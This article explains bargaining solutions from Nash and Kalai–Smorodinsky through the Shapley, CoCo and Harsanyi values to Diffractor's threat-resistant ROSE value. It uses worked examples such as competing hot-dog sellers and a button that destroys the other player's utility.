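# Diffractor's ROSE value: a bargaining solution that resists threats

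## What a bargaining solution is, and three older ones

A bargaining solution is a rule for situations in which several parties could gain by cooperating but want different things. It takes a description of the situation and returns one outcome for them to settle on. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Diffractor published *Unifying Bargaining*, a sequence of four posts on the forum LessWrong. The first post introduces several well-known bargaining solutions. The second, *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, shows that three of them (the Nash solution, the Shapley value, and the CoCo value for games in which players can pay each other) are special cases of a solution that the economist John Harsanyi found in 1963. The third, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, argues that Harsanyi's solution rewards whoever can threaten most. The fourth proposes a replacement, the ROSE value,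 short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction.

### Utilities, frontiers and fallbacks

Diffractor's first example is a couple choosing a restaurant. Neither will go alone, so if they can't agree they eat cold canned soup at home, the option both like least. A utility function represents their preferences as numbers, so that we can analyse the choice mathematically. Suppose Alice is indifferent between Italian food for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of her favourite restaurant and a 20% chance of soup. If soup scores 0 and her favourite scores 1, Italian scores 0.8.

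The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from the fact that if $u$ describes a person's preferences, then so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$. So we can't tell from a score of 0.8 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob which of them enjoys the dinner more.

Each restaurant is now a point on a plane, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. A coin flip between two restaurants is the point halfway between them. If the couple can randomise, their possible outcomes fill a convex region, meaning one without dents. The Pareto frontier is the part of the region's edge where neither can do better without the other doing worse. In Diffractor's example, both diners would prefer a coin flip between sushi and Italian to a Chinese restaurant, so the Chinese restaurant lies inside the frontier, even though it looks like a decent compromise.

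The soup is the disagreement point, meaning the payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. In a pure bargaining game like this one, each player has a veto, so the disagreement point is obvious. In most games, people can act without anyone's consent, and the game's description doesn't specify a disagreement point. A player can still work out its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Suppose a shopkeeper would earn 70 on the high street, or 40 there if a rival opened next door, and 50 across town whatever the rival did. Her maximin value is 50, which she can guarantee by opening across town.

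Transferable utility is the further assumption that players can pay each other in a currency that each values linearly, so that the thousandth dollar matters as much as the first. One commenter doubted that this fits human beings, and it doesn't fit them over large sums. But it greatly simplifies the mathematics. Utilities are measured in dollars, nobody can rescale their own without rescaling everyone's, and the frontier becomes a straight line, since each dollar one player gives up goes to the other. Nash observed that here his solution gives both bargainers the same money profit.

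### A neutral point that aliens might also find

Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 counts a person who hardly cares about food as much as one who cares intensely, which seems to ignore something important. Diffractor has several answers. The most important one for what follows is that a perfectly selfish person with mild preferences has no reason to bargain any less hard than one with strong preferences. The relevant case is more like negotiating over a pile of resources with nonsentient aliens who are willing to fight for it than like a couple choosing dinner. Appeals to need or strength of feeling won't sway the aliens, but what each side would get without a deal does matter.

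For this reason Diffractor avoids the word "fair" and uses a made-up word, "chaa", instead. In a game where everyone wants to avoid a destructive conflict, a chaa outcome is a mathematically distinguished point, neutral enough that aliens would probably think of it too. It may not match what a human would call fair.

Diffractor takes three properties as basic for any such point:

- Pareto optimality. The outcome lies on the frontier. If a proposed rule left both players short of it, they could treat its outcome as a new disagreement point, bargain again and both gain.
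- Scale-and-shift invariance. Replacing a player's $u$ by $au+b$ leaves the chosen outcome as it was, because the player's preferences haven't changed.
- Symmetry. If the region looks the same with the players swapped, they get the same payoff.

Most people in the field accept these axioms, but the axioms don't single out one outcome. That requires another axiom, and the two best-known solutions add different ones.

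### Nash against Kalai–Smorodinsky

Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution is the point that maximises the product of the two gains, $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rival. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the best gain that player could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

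$$\frac{u_1-d_1}{u_1^{\max}-d_1}=\frac{u_2-d_2}{u_2^{\max}-d_2}$$

Here $u_i^{\max}$ is the most that player $i$ could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point.

Suppose Alice and Bob have three options and a disagreement point of (0, 0), with Alice's payoff listed first. Bob's favourite gives (0, 1), a compromise gives (0.8, 0.6), and Alice's favourite gives (1, 0). The frontier is two straight segments that meet at the compromise. Between Bob's favourite and the compromise, Bob loses half a unit for every unit Alice gains; past the compromise, he loses three. The product of their gains peaks at the compromise, where it is 0.48, so the Nash solution is (0.8, 0.6). Both players' best possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal payoffs, and the frontier point with equal payoffs is (2/3, 2/3). They can reach it with a lottery that gives a 5/6 chance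 of the compromise and a 1/6 chance of Bob's favourite. Alice would prefer to use Nash's rule, and Bob would prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky.

In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) shows that when both players' utilities run from 0 to 1, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky points can be at most $\sqrt{5}/6$ apart, or about 0.37. In the example above, the distance is about 0.15. The extreme case has corners at (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (1, 0), so Alice can have half of what she wants before Bob loses anything. Nash picks (1/2, 1) and Kalai–Smorodinsky picks (2/3, 2/3), which gives Bob a third less. Steinerberger suggests that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives no weight to Bob's stronger position, while Nash perhaps gives it too much.

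Kalai–Smorodinsky relies on an extra axiom, individual monotonicity. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies the solution to statistical learning, lists it alongside the three basic properties. Roughly, the axiom requires that if Bob's options improve while both players' best payoffs stay the same, Bob doesn't end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose the frontier in the example is stretched so that it runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.55) and then drops to (1, 0). For any payoff above zero that Alice gets, Bob can now have more than before. But the product of their payoffs is now greatest at (1, 0.55), so Bob's payoff under Nash's rule falls from 0.6 to 0.55, while under Kalai–Smorodinsky it rises from 0.67 to 0.69.

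That seems to count against the Nash solution, though Diffractor is a little less sure, because utilities have no fixed scale. The same change in the diagram could come just from Bob rating the middling options differently relative to his favourite, and it is less obvious that he should gain from that.

### The bargaining-chips objection

Nash's own extra axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if some options disappear and the chosen outcome is still available, the choice stays the same. Nash's proof first rescales both utilities so that the point with the greatest product becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, because a small step towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product. The whole region therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side on the line $u_1+u_2=2$. In the square, symmetry and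 Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By the axiom, (1, 1) is still the choice when the points that weren't in the original region are removed.

Diffractor calls this axiom "extremely baffling". Options that lopsidedly favour you are bargaining chips, because you can offer to give them up if the other side gives up its own. The axiom implies that you could lose all your chips while the other side keeps its own, and the deal wouldn't change. In the three-corner example, if we delete every outcome that gives Alice more than 0.8, Nash's solution doesn't change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution shifts from (2/3, 2/3) to (4/7, 5/7), because Alice's best gain is now 0.8 while Bob's is still 1. Alice ends up with about 0.1 less.

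Economists have long made a similar complaint. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) objects that the axiom requires the same choice even when the deletion has shifted the balance of power. Nakamura's weaker version applies only if the players' best payoffs are equal to each other both before and after the deletion, so it doesn't cover the case just described. Together with standard axioms, it allows a family of solutions ranging from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

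Nash did offer a defence. If two rational people would settle on some bargain when a large set of options is open to them, they should be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue certain other bargains, as long as the one they would settle on stays available. That agreement leaves them with a smaller set, so the smaller set should have the same solution. The last step seems weak. Two people who set options aside because they already know where they will end up have conceded nothing, and the argument treats them the same as people who never had those options, who are in a different position.

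Commenters on Diffractor's post defended the axiom on other grounds. One said that it makes the result robust to how we define the game, which matters because someone has to decide which options to list. This commenter agreed that the axiom is counterintuitive once the game is fixed. Another argued that we can't call an axiom intuitive or baffling until we know what the solution is for. For example, the designer of a file-sharing protocol wants files to move quickly and has no interest in anyone's bargaining chips, and the best design is still the best if an inferior one becomes unavailable. Nakamura concedes that the criticism of the axiom loses its force where some outside standard of welfare already exists.

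### Two uses for a solution

A commenter on the fourth post gave two uses for a chaa point. A community might want an impartial norm for dividing gains that doesn't give the people who follow it perverse incentives. Or two strangers who haven't been able to discuss norms might need a focal point, an allocation with properties striking enough that each can expect the other to think of it too. For the first use, we need to ask what people would do to exploit the norm, and for the second, uniqueness matters a good deal.

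Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, takes up one version of that question: which split of a dollar needs the least enforcement when a norm prescribes the shares but either player may try to grab more? Suppose first that any grab carries the same probability $r$ of leaving the grabber with nothing. A cheat might as well go for the whole dollar, so a player will respect the norm if the prescribed share is worth at least $1-r$ of what the whole dollar is worth to that player. The player with the smaller fraction is more tempted, so the split that needs the lowest $r$ is the one that equalises the fractions, which is Kalai–Smorodinsky's. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises at least in proportion to the size of the grab, small grabs are the hardest to deter, and the Nash split is the easiest to sustain. Which rule is the better norm therefore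 depends on how the community punishes cheats. Tatur considers only the temptation to take more than one's share, while Diffractor's later posts concern the temptation to acquire ways of hurting the other side before the bargaining starts.

### The Shapley value

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, as described so far, are for two players who can each block a deal. A joint project with many contributors is a different problem, because some of them may be able to produce something without the rest. The standard answer is the Shapley value, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper *A Value for n-Person Games*, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

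Imagine that the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and that each takes whatever their arrival adds to the total that the people in the room can produce. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ can produce by itself, player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

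The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are in the room when $i$ walks in. Diffractor lists five properties that together determine this formula: the players receive the whole total; a player who never adds anything gets nothing; interchangeable players get equal amounts; multiplying the total multiplies every share by the same factor; and a player's share of two projects combined is the sum of the shares from each.

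One commenter worked through the example of a factory with one owner and ten workers, where each worker adds 1 if the owner is present and nothing otherwise. A worker arrives after the owner half the time, and so gets 0.5. On average, five workers arrive before the owner, who therefore gets 5.

A reader objected to the second of Diffractor's properties because they wanted people who can't contribute to get a share anyway. Another commenter replied that such people have nothing to bargain with, and that if non-contributors could claim shares, anybody could demand extra ones for a pet rock or an imaginary friend. By this reasoning, the division shouldn't depend on how many people someone claims to be. The Shapley value does give nothing to players who contribute nothing, but it can change when one player is split into two. The commenter with the factory also tried replacing the owner with two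 co-owners, both of whom the factory needs. Each worker now adds something only when arriving after both co-owners, which happens a third of the time, so the ten workers together get 3.33 instead of 5. The co-owners get 3.33 each, or 6.67 together, while the single owner got 5.

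## The CoCo value, what it unifies, and why it rewards threats

The Nash solution requires a disagreement point, and the Shapley value requires knowing what each group can produce alone. Most games specify neither, because what one side earns depends on what the other side does. For two players who can pay each other, the CoCo value (short for cooperative-competitive) requires only the payoffs. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, built it from two kinds of game in which the answer is obvious. Ehud Kalai is also the Kalai of Kalai–Smorodinsky.

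If two players always receive the same payoff, they should pick whichever outcome pays best. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and each should play for its maximin value. John von Neumann proved that in a zero-sum game the two maximin values add up to zero, provided the players can randomise, so neither player can expect more. Any two-player game is the sum of one game of each kind:

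$$(U_1,U_2)=\left(\frac{U_1+U_2}{2},\frac{U_1+U_2}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{U_1-U_2}{2},\frac{U_2-U_1}{2}\right)$$

A player's CoCo value is the best payoff in the cooperative game plus that player's maximin value in the competitive one.

Diffractor adapts an example from the Kalais. Bob and Alice sell hot dogs, and each must choose between the beach and the airport. The beach has twice as many customers as the airport, and Alice makes twice as much per customer as Bob. If they choose the same place, they split its customers.

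| Bob, Alice | Payoffs (Bob/Alice) | Cooperative game (each) | Competitive game (Bob/Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, beach | 50/100 | 75 | −25/25 |
| Beach, airport | 100/100 | 100 | 0/0 |
| Airport, beach | 50/200 | 125 | −75/75 |
| Airport, airport | 25/50 | 37.5 | −12.5/12.5 |

In the best outcome of the cooperative game, Bob goes to the airport, Alice goes to the beach, and each gets 125. In the competitive game, both do better at the beach wherever the other goes, so Bob gets −25 and Alice gets 25. Adding the two games gives a CoCo value of 100 for Bob and 150 for Alice. In practice, Bob earns 50 at the airport, Alice earns 200 at the beach, and Alice pays Bob 50. They never play the competitive game, which only determines the size of the payment.

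The same numbers come out of an older idea. In 1953 Nash published a second bargaining paper, for games without a fixed disagreement point, and Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe how it works when players can pay each other. Each player first declares a threat, meaning the strategy it will use if talks fail. Suppose the two threats would produce payoffs of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the best joint total is $s$. The players take the best total and split the improvement equally, so player 1 gets

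$$\pi_1+\tfrac12(s-\pi_1-\pi_2)=\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

The choice of threat doesn't affect $s$, so player 1 wants the threat that would leave it furthest ahead of player 2, and player 2 wants the reverse. This is the competitive game again. In the hot-dog example, both sellers threaten to go to the beach. If they both went, they would get 50 and 100. That total is 100 short of the best possible, so the CoCo value gives each seller 50 more than they would get at the beach.

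Kalai and Kalai (2011) note in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that the solutions of Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten also give this result when payments are possible. Even the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree here, because both players have the same best possible gain, so equal fractions of it are equal amounts. If a vendor would sell a burrito for as little as \$2 and a tourist would pay up to \$14, both rules set the price at \$8.

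### The Kalais' axioms

The Kalais proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms:

- Pareto optimality. The players get the largest possible total.
- Shift invariance. If one player receives an extra \$100 whatever happens, that player's value rises by \$100 and the other's stays the same.
- Payoff dominance. A player who comes out ahead in every outcome doesn't get the lower value.
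- Invariance to redundant strategies. Adding a move that a player could already imitate by randomising changes nothing.
- Action monotonicity. An extra move never lowers the value of the player who gains it.
- Information monotonicity. Extra information never lowers it either.

The first five are enough when nobody has private information. The Kalais also show that neither player ever gets less than its maximin value.

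Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that action monotonicity fails in ordinary play, but they defend it from an arbiter's point of view. An arbiter wants the largest possible total, and so shouldn't punish players for revealing what they can do.

### More than two players

To extend the CoCo value to a larger group, Diffractor first rearranges the Shapley formula. Pairing each group with the group of everyone left out of it gives

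$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\bigl(v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr)$$

So a player's share depends on how much better the groups containing that player do than the players outside them. The n-player CoCo value replaces the difference in the brackets with $\delta(S)$, the value of a zero-sum game in which the members of $S$ act as one player, everyone else acts as another, and each side tries to maximise its own total minus the other's. If the players enter a room in random order, each player gets the average of $\delta$ for the group in the room just after they enter.

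Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which two players each choose between two moves, and a third has no choice to make. If both choose the first move, all three players get 2. If both choose the second, all three get 1, and if they choose differently, nobody gets anything. The best outcome is 2 each. But the formula gives about 2.22 to each of the first two players and 1.56 to the third, who in effect pays the others not to bring about a worse outcome.

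Kohlberg and Neyman also proved that only this rule satisfies a different set of five axioms. Four are versions of the Shapley value's properties, without the one about multiplying the total. The fifth, balanced threats, requires that if $\delta(S)$ is zero for every group, including the group of all the players, everyone gets zero. Kohlberg and Neyman leave out payoff dominance, which they consider unreasonable for more than two players. They also leave out action monotonicity, which follows from these five axioms.

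### An imaginary currency

If Bob and Alice can't pay each other but can still randomise, their frontier is the straight line from 100/100 to 50/200, along which Alice loses two units of utility for each unit Bob gains. Every point on a frontier maximises some weighted sum of the players' utilities, and the slope at that point determines the weights, which are called importance weights. Here they are 2 for Bob and 1 for Alice, and the sum $2U_{\text{Bob}}+U_{\text{Alice}}$ equals 300 all along the line.

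We can also read the weights as exchange rates. Diffractor imagines a currency that the players could spend on small moves along the frontier, with a unit of utility costing Bob 2 coins and Alice 1. To test a frontier point, we multiply each player's payoffs by that player's weight, find the CoCo value in coins, and divide by the weights to convert it back into utility. The result is usually a different point, and often an impossible one. If it is the point we started from, Diffractor calls it a CoCo equilibrium. Neither player owes the other a payment there, so the currency doesn't need to exist.

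Alice's favourite outcome, 50/200, is a corner, so more than one pair of weights fits it, including 1 and 1. With those weights, the calculation again gives 100/150, which the sellers can't reach without payments. With weights of 2 for Bob and 1 for Alice, Bob's payoffs double and the game becomes symmetric, so each player gets 150. That converts back to 75 coins for Bob, 25 fewer than he would get with payments, and an unchanged 150 for Alice. This outcome is the midpoint of the frontier, and they can reach it by tossing a coin to decide who gets the beach.

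Rescaling doesn't affect the answer. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by 100, her weight falls by the same factor and the two changes cancel.

In a pure bargaining game, this procedure gives the Nash solution. Either player can veto a deal and bring about the disagreement point, so the CoCo value gives both the same gain over it, measured in coins:

$$a_1(x_1-d_1)=a_2(x_2-d_2)$$

A small move along the frontier satisfies $a_1\,dx_1+a_2\,dx_2=0$. At the maximum of the Nash product, it also satisfies $(x_2-d_2)\,dx_1+(x_1-d_1)\,dx_2=0$. Combining the two conditions gives the same equation.

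Diffractor's unification doesn't cover Kalai–Smorodinsky, which remains a rival. In the earlier three-option example, Kalai–Smorodinsky picked (2/3, 2/3), where Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is 2. Alice therefore gains 2/3 of a coin and Bob gains 4/3, so the CoCo calculation would have Bob pay Alice, which moves them to a different point. At Nash's choice of (0.8, 0.6), weights of 3 and 4 are valid for that corner and give both players a gain of 2.4 coins, so neither pays the other.

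### Harsanyi got there first

Diffractor found this solution by extending the CoCo value to games without payments. Harsanyi had found it in 1963, in *A Simplified Bargaining Model for the n-Person Cooperative Game*, by extending Nash's solution to games with no given disagreement point.

In both versions, every coalition $S$ has a joint strategy that it would use against everyone else. Player $i$ would get $u_i^S$ if $S$ and the rest carried out their strategies. The outcome for the whole group must lie on the frontier, and the same weights must apply to every coalition. Each coalition's strategy must maximise its members' weighted total payoff minus that of everyone else. The versions differ only in how the members of a coalition share what they get. Diffractor gives them Shapley-style shares, while Harsanyi has them bargain by Nash's rule.

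Diffractor's main theorem is that the two ways of sharing are equivalent. The easiest way to see why is through what Harsanyi thought of as dividends. Each coalition promises each member a dividend, and a member's payoff in $S$ is the sum of the dividends from $S$ and from every smaller coalition inside it that includes them. The dividends from the smaller coalitions add up to a fallback, $t_i^S$, and Nash's rule then requires, for any two members,

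$$a_i(u_i^S-t_i^S)=a_j(u_j^S-t_j^S)$$

So, in coins, each coalition gives all its members the same dividend. You can also compute the Shapley value by splitting the new surplus each coalition creates equally among its members, so the two conditions match. Diffractor proves this with a long calculation using alternating sums, and admits to not seeing why Harsanyi's fallbacks make sense for coalitions of more than two players.

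Harsanyi proved that a solution exists under three assumptions: payoffs are bounded, the set of possible payoffs isn't flat in any direction, and the frontier has no corners. The first excludes games with unlimited payments, and the third excludes the hot-dog game without payments. Harsanyi suggested treating a frontier with corners as the limit of smooth ones, and Diffractor expects that to work, but neither proved it.

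Harsanyi stated that the solution is unique for two players, for pure bargaining games and for games with payments, but not necessarily for larger games in general. Diffractor found no counterexample to uniqueness in the 1963 paper or in the work it cites as a source for one, and worried that nobody had checked the claim. Diffractor later commented that Harsanyi apparently did have an example with several solutions, and had suggested a further round of bargaining to choose between them.

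### Paying Bob not to press the button

In a variant of the hot-dog game with payments, Bob has a button that destroys 1,000 of Alice's utility. He can press it from either location without losing any utility himself. The best cooperative outcome stays the same, because pressing the button only lowers the total. In the competitive game, Bob always presses it, which raises his result from −25 to 475. The CoCo value becomes 600 for Bob and −350 for Alice. Alice earns 200 at the beach and owes Bob 550, including 500 for not pressing the button.

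If Alice gets an identical button, the split goes back to 100/150, so both sellers have a reason to get one. Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that people who expect others to use the rule can gain by inventing nastier ways to hurt them, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

Diffractor concludes that action monotonicity is the axiom to drop, and the button example shows where the Kalais' uniqueness proof uses it. If Bob's only move is to go to the beach and press the button, he finishes at least 950 ahead of Alice wherever she goes, so by payoff dominance and shift invariance his value must be at least 950 above hers. The proof also shows that the value stays the same if the players can agree to raise any outcome to the best total by equal amounts, so it adds that option. With a total of 250 and a lead of at least 950, Bob gets at least 600. By action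 monotonicity, he still gets at least 600 when his other moves are restored, and the same argument from Alice's side gives her at least −350.

Giving the moves back is the doubtful step. Alice might reasonably pay Bob a lot if, through no choice of his own, he had to press the button unless they made a deal, but that doesn't mean she should pay him as much when he could leave it alone.

The game of Chicken gives a reason to doubt the axiom. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If your car never had a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve and you do well. Adding a wheel lets your opponent demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes you worse off.

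A commenter replied using functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that works out best, given that others may predict it. A driver who still has a steering wheel can adopt the policy of going straight whenever bargaining fails, so the CoCo value doesn't depend on an absurd hypothetical about people who have lost their other options. That seems right, but the opponent can adopt the same policy, and Alice can adopt a policy of never paying for buttons. The freedom to choose a policy therefore doesn't determine which side should give way.

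Dropping action monotonicity also means giving up at least one of Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms, since together they imply it. Balanced threats seems like the one to give up. Suppose Bob decides whether Alice gains a dollar or loses one, but he loses a dollar either way, so he has no reason of his own to hurt her. The best total is zero, and the best Bob can do in a fight is make Alice lose a dollar too, which leaves them even. Every $\delta(S)$ is therefore zero, and under the axiom both of them get zero, so Alice must give Bob the dollar she gains.

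This is what we want for some purposes, such as forecasting corruption. Kohlberg and Neyman use the value to estimate how much an official could extract in bribes. An official who must approve or block a large number of equally valuable projects together can expect about a quarter of what they are worth. If two officials both have to approve, they can expect about 42% between them. But few people would want to use the value as a norm for dividing the gains.

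The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the second post, doubted that there was a real problem. She attributed the feeling of ugliness to empathy and morality. In her view, empathy belongs in the utility functions, where it already softens the result. Morality reflects bargains that people have already struck, and thinking about raw threats feels like discarding those bargains and starting again. Neither would show that the solution is wrong as an ideal.

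The example supports the point about empathy. If pressing the button would distress Bob as much as losing 400, the threat brings him 300 instead of 500. But he would still gain by acquiring the button, and Kosoy's reply doesn't address what players do before the bargaining starts. The Kalais' arbiter has the same problem, because rewarding Bob for revealing his button adds nothing to the total.

### A fallback that players would actually carry out

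Under the CoCo value, players choose threats for their effect on the deal, and they might regret those choices if talks failed. Diffractor's first attempt at a replacement makes the fallback an equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for itself given what the other does. The players still split the surplus over the fallback equally.

The proposal uses correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. In Chicken, a traffic light could be the signal. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, which have no shared signal. Mixing two correlated equilibria also gives another correlated equilibrium, which isn't generally true of Nash equilibria.

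Diffractor names two problems. The first is that a game can have many correlated equilibria, and the proposal gives no way to choose among them. In the hot-dog game, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to be at the beach, and so is either arrangement that separates them, because neither seller would gain by moving alone. Depending on which equilibrium is the fallback, the final split is 100/150, 50/200 or 125/125. The proposal also doesn't exclude Bob's button when pressing it is free, since he loses nothing by following a recommendation to press it. It would exclude the button if pressing it cost him even a cent.

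The second problem arises with more than two players. Shapley-style shares require a value for each coalition, which depends on whether the players outside it act as a team or individually. Diffractor found no principled way to decide between the two, called the proposal "fairly dissatisfying", and asked readers to treat the question as open.

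## The ROSE value for two players

Diffractor's fourth post begins with games in which only Bob has choices, and all Alice can do is pay him. If no sensible rule exists for games this simple, there is little hope of finding one for games in general.

Suppose Bob chooses between X, which gives Alice nothing and Bob 10, and Y, which gives Alice 6 and Bob 5. Bob prefers X, but Y has the better total, 11 against 10. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make him choose Y. He gets 5 from Y itself, so she pays him another 5 (and a cent to tip the balance) and keeps 1. In any game of this kind, Bob gets his own maximum and Alice gets the rest of the best total:

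$$\text{Bob: }\max_b U_B(b)\qquad\text{Alice: }\max_b\bigl[U_A(b)+U_B(b)\bigr]-\max_b U_B(b)$$

The CoCo value gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 10.5. In the competitive game, Bob would choose X, which puts him 10 ahead of her, so he gets 5 more than half the best total.

### Why not split the surplus equally?

Bob really would choose X if there were no deal, so it seems natural to treat X as the fallback and split the extra point equally. The proposal in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* amounts to this when only Bob can move. Here it gives the same answer as the CoCo value, 0.5 and 10.5.

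However, this rule isn't continuous, so a tiny change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the division. Suppose Bob's payoff from X falls to 5.01. X is still his favourite, and Y improves on it by 5.99 in total, so an equal split gives Alice about 3 and Bob about 8. If his payoff from X falls slightly further, to 4.99, Y becomes his favourite. There is then no surplus to split, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 5, about 3 less than he got when his payoff from X was 0.02 higher.

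The ROSE value moves from (5.99, 5.01) to (6, 5), with Alice's payoff listed first. A slight change in payoffs can change which move a player likes best, but it only slightly changes the most that player can get. The ROSE formula uses only this maximum payoff.

Diffractor told a commenter that continuity is appealing partly for its own sake and partly because small conditional payments should be able to undo a small change in someone's preferences. The commenter would still have given up continuity for a rule that resisted threats better. Continuity isn't needed for Diffractor's main argument, a proof that ROSE is the only rule for these games that satisfies five other axioms.

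### The uniqueness proof

Three of the axioms come from the Kalais' list: Pareto optimality, invariance to redundant strategies, and action monotonicity, which here applies only to Bob. The other two are:

- Maximin dominance. Each player gets at least its maximin value.
- Threat resistance. Adding costless buttons that burn utility, and that work alongside any move, changes nothing.

Action monotonicity makes sense here, even though Diffractor blamed it for the CoCo value's weakness to threats. An extra move can hurt Bob only if Alice can take advantage of it, as the other driver does in Chicken, and here she can only pay him.

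With the numbers above, the proof has four steps:

1. Start with a different game, in which Bob can choose Y or press a button that gives Alice 1 and himself 10. He can guarantee himself 10, and Alice gets at least 1 whatever he does. The best total is 11, so they must get exactly (1, 10).
2. Let Bob also burn some of his own utility or Alice's, alongside either move. By threat resistance, the answer is still (1, 10).
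3. Add X. Bob could already produce the payoffs of X by pressing the button and burning 1 point of Alice's utility, so X is redundant and the answer doesn't change.
4. Take away the button and the power to burn, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost moves, so he gets at most 10. He can guarantee 10 by choosing X, so he gets exactly 10. The best total is still 11, so Alice gets 1.

The CoCo value also gives (1, 10) in the first step. It differs from ROSE in the second step because it gives Bob more for being able to destroy Alice's utility. X can be seen as the button combined with a threat worth 1 point, and the CoCo value gives Bob an extra half point for that threat.

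### When both players can act

In the one-actor game, Alice makes an offer and Bob responds. If both players have moves, each wants to commit first. In Chicken, a driver can commit to going straight and dismiss any objection as a threat, but two drivers who reason this way will crash. One LessWrong commenter argues that a threatener has the same reason to ignore refusals as a target has to ignore threats.

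Diffractor deals with this by considering both orders and taking the average. An initiative game is a version of the original game in which the players are ranked by who commits first. Suppose player 1 has the initiative. It commits to a strategy $\nu$, expecting player 2 to respond with whatever is best for player 2. It then offers to pay player 2 just enough to choose the response with the best joint total instead. The most that player 1 can keep in this way is its extractable surplus:

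$$S_1=\max_{\nu}\Bigl(\max_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu,w}[U_1+U_2]-\max_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu,w}[U_2]\Bigr)$$

Here $w$ is player 2's response. The first term in the brackets is the best total player 2 can bring about, and the second is what player 2 could get by rejecting the offer.

Player 2 can then make a counteroffer. If player 1 plays its part in the best outcome of the whole game, player 2 will make sure that it gets $S_1$ and a cent more. Player 2 keeps the rest, $M-S_1$, where $M$ is the best total in the game. So player 1 gets $S_1$ in one order and $M-S_2$ in the other, and its ROSE value is the average:

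$$R_1=\tfrac12 S_1+\tfrac12(M-S_2)=\tfrac12 M+\tfrac12(S_1-S_2)$$

This has the same form as the CoCo value, except that each player tries to get as much as possible for itself instead of trying to finish as far ahead of the other as possible.

In the hot-dog game, if Alice has the initiative, she goes to the beach. Bob would then earn 50 at either place, and the best total is 250, with him at the airport, so her extractable surplus is 200. If she committed to the airport, she could extract only 100. If Bob has the initiative, he goes to the beach. Alice would then earn 100 at either place, and the best total is 200, so he can extract 100. The ROSE value gives Alice 175 and Bob 75, compared with 150 and 100 under the CoCo value.

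Alice pays Bob 25 to go to the airport, half what she would pay under the CoCo value. Once she has committed to the beach, Bob would gain nothing by joining her there, and she would lose 100. The CoCo value lets him charge 50 for staying away. Under ROSE, he can charge only a cent when she commits first, and he gets the equivalent of a 50-point payment only when he has the initiative.

### Two restrictions on the second player

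The first restriction is that player 2 only responds. If player 2 could announce a policy, it could promise to hurt player 1 unless player 1 gave in. Player 1 could then announce how it would treat such policies, and so on without end. Diffractor thinks that at every level above the lowest, the best strategy is to threaten as much harm as possible. At the lowest level, player 1 never regrets having more moves, and neither side tries to extort the other. That is a good reason to want players to stop there, but Diffractor has no argument from more basic assumptions that rational players would stop there.

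The second restriction is that player 2 can see the probabilities in player 1's strategy but not the resulting move. Diffractor credits Alex Mennen with a game that shows why. Alice says heads, tails or pass, and Bob says heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match, loses 1 to him if they don't, and wins 0.5 from him if she passes. Bob can limit his expected loss to 0.5 by choosing at random. But if the second player could see the first player's move, Alice would win 0.5 by passing when she went first and 1 by matching Bob when she went second. Bob's average loss over the two orders would be 0.75, more than the 0.5 he could limit it to by himself. If only the probabilities are visible, he loses 0.5 in both orders.

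At first, Diffractor had no uniqueness proof for games in which both players act. Diffractor later edited the post to say that the one-actor proof can be adapted, but that the adapted proof needs axioms that aren't obvious enough to be fully satisfying.

### Refusing unfair splits without losing the whole deal

Another way to understand the formula is through a rule Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. The rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. This is a compromise between accepting any deal that beats having no deal, which leads people who know this to offer you very little, and refusing every deal you consider unfair, which can leave both sides with nothing when they honestly disagree about fairness.

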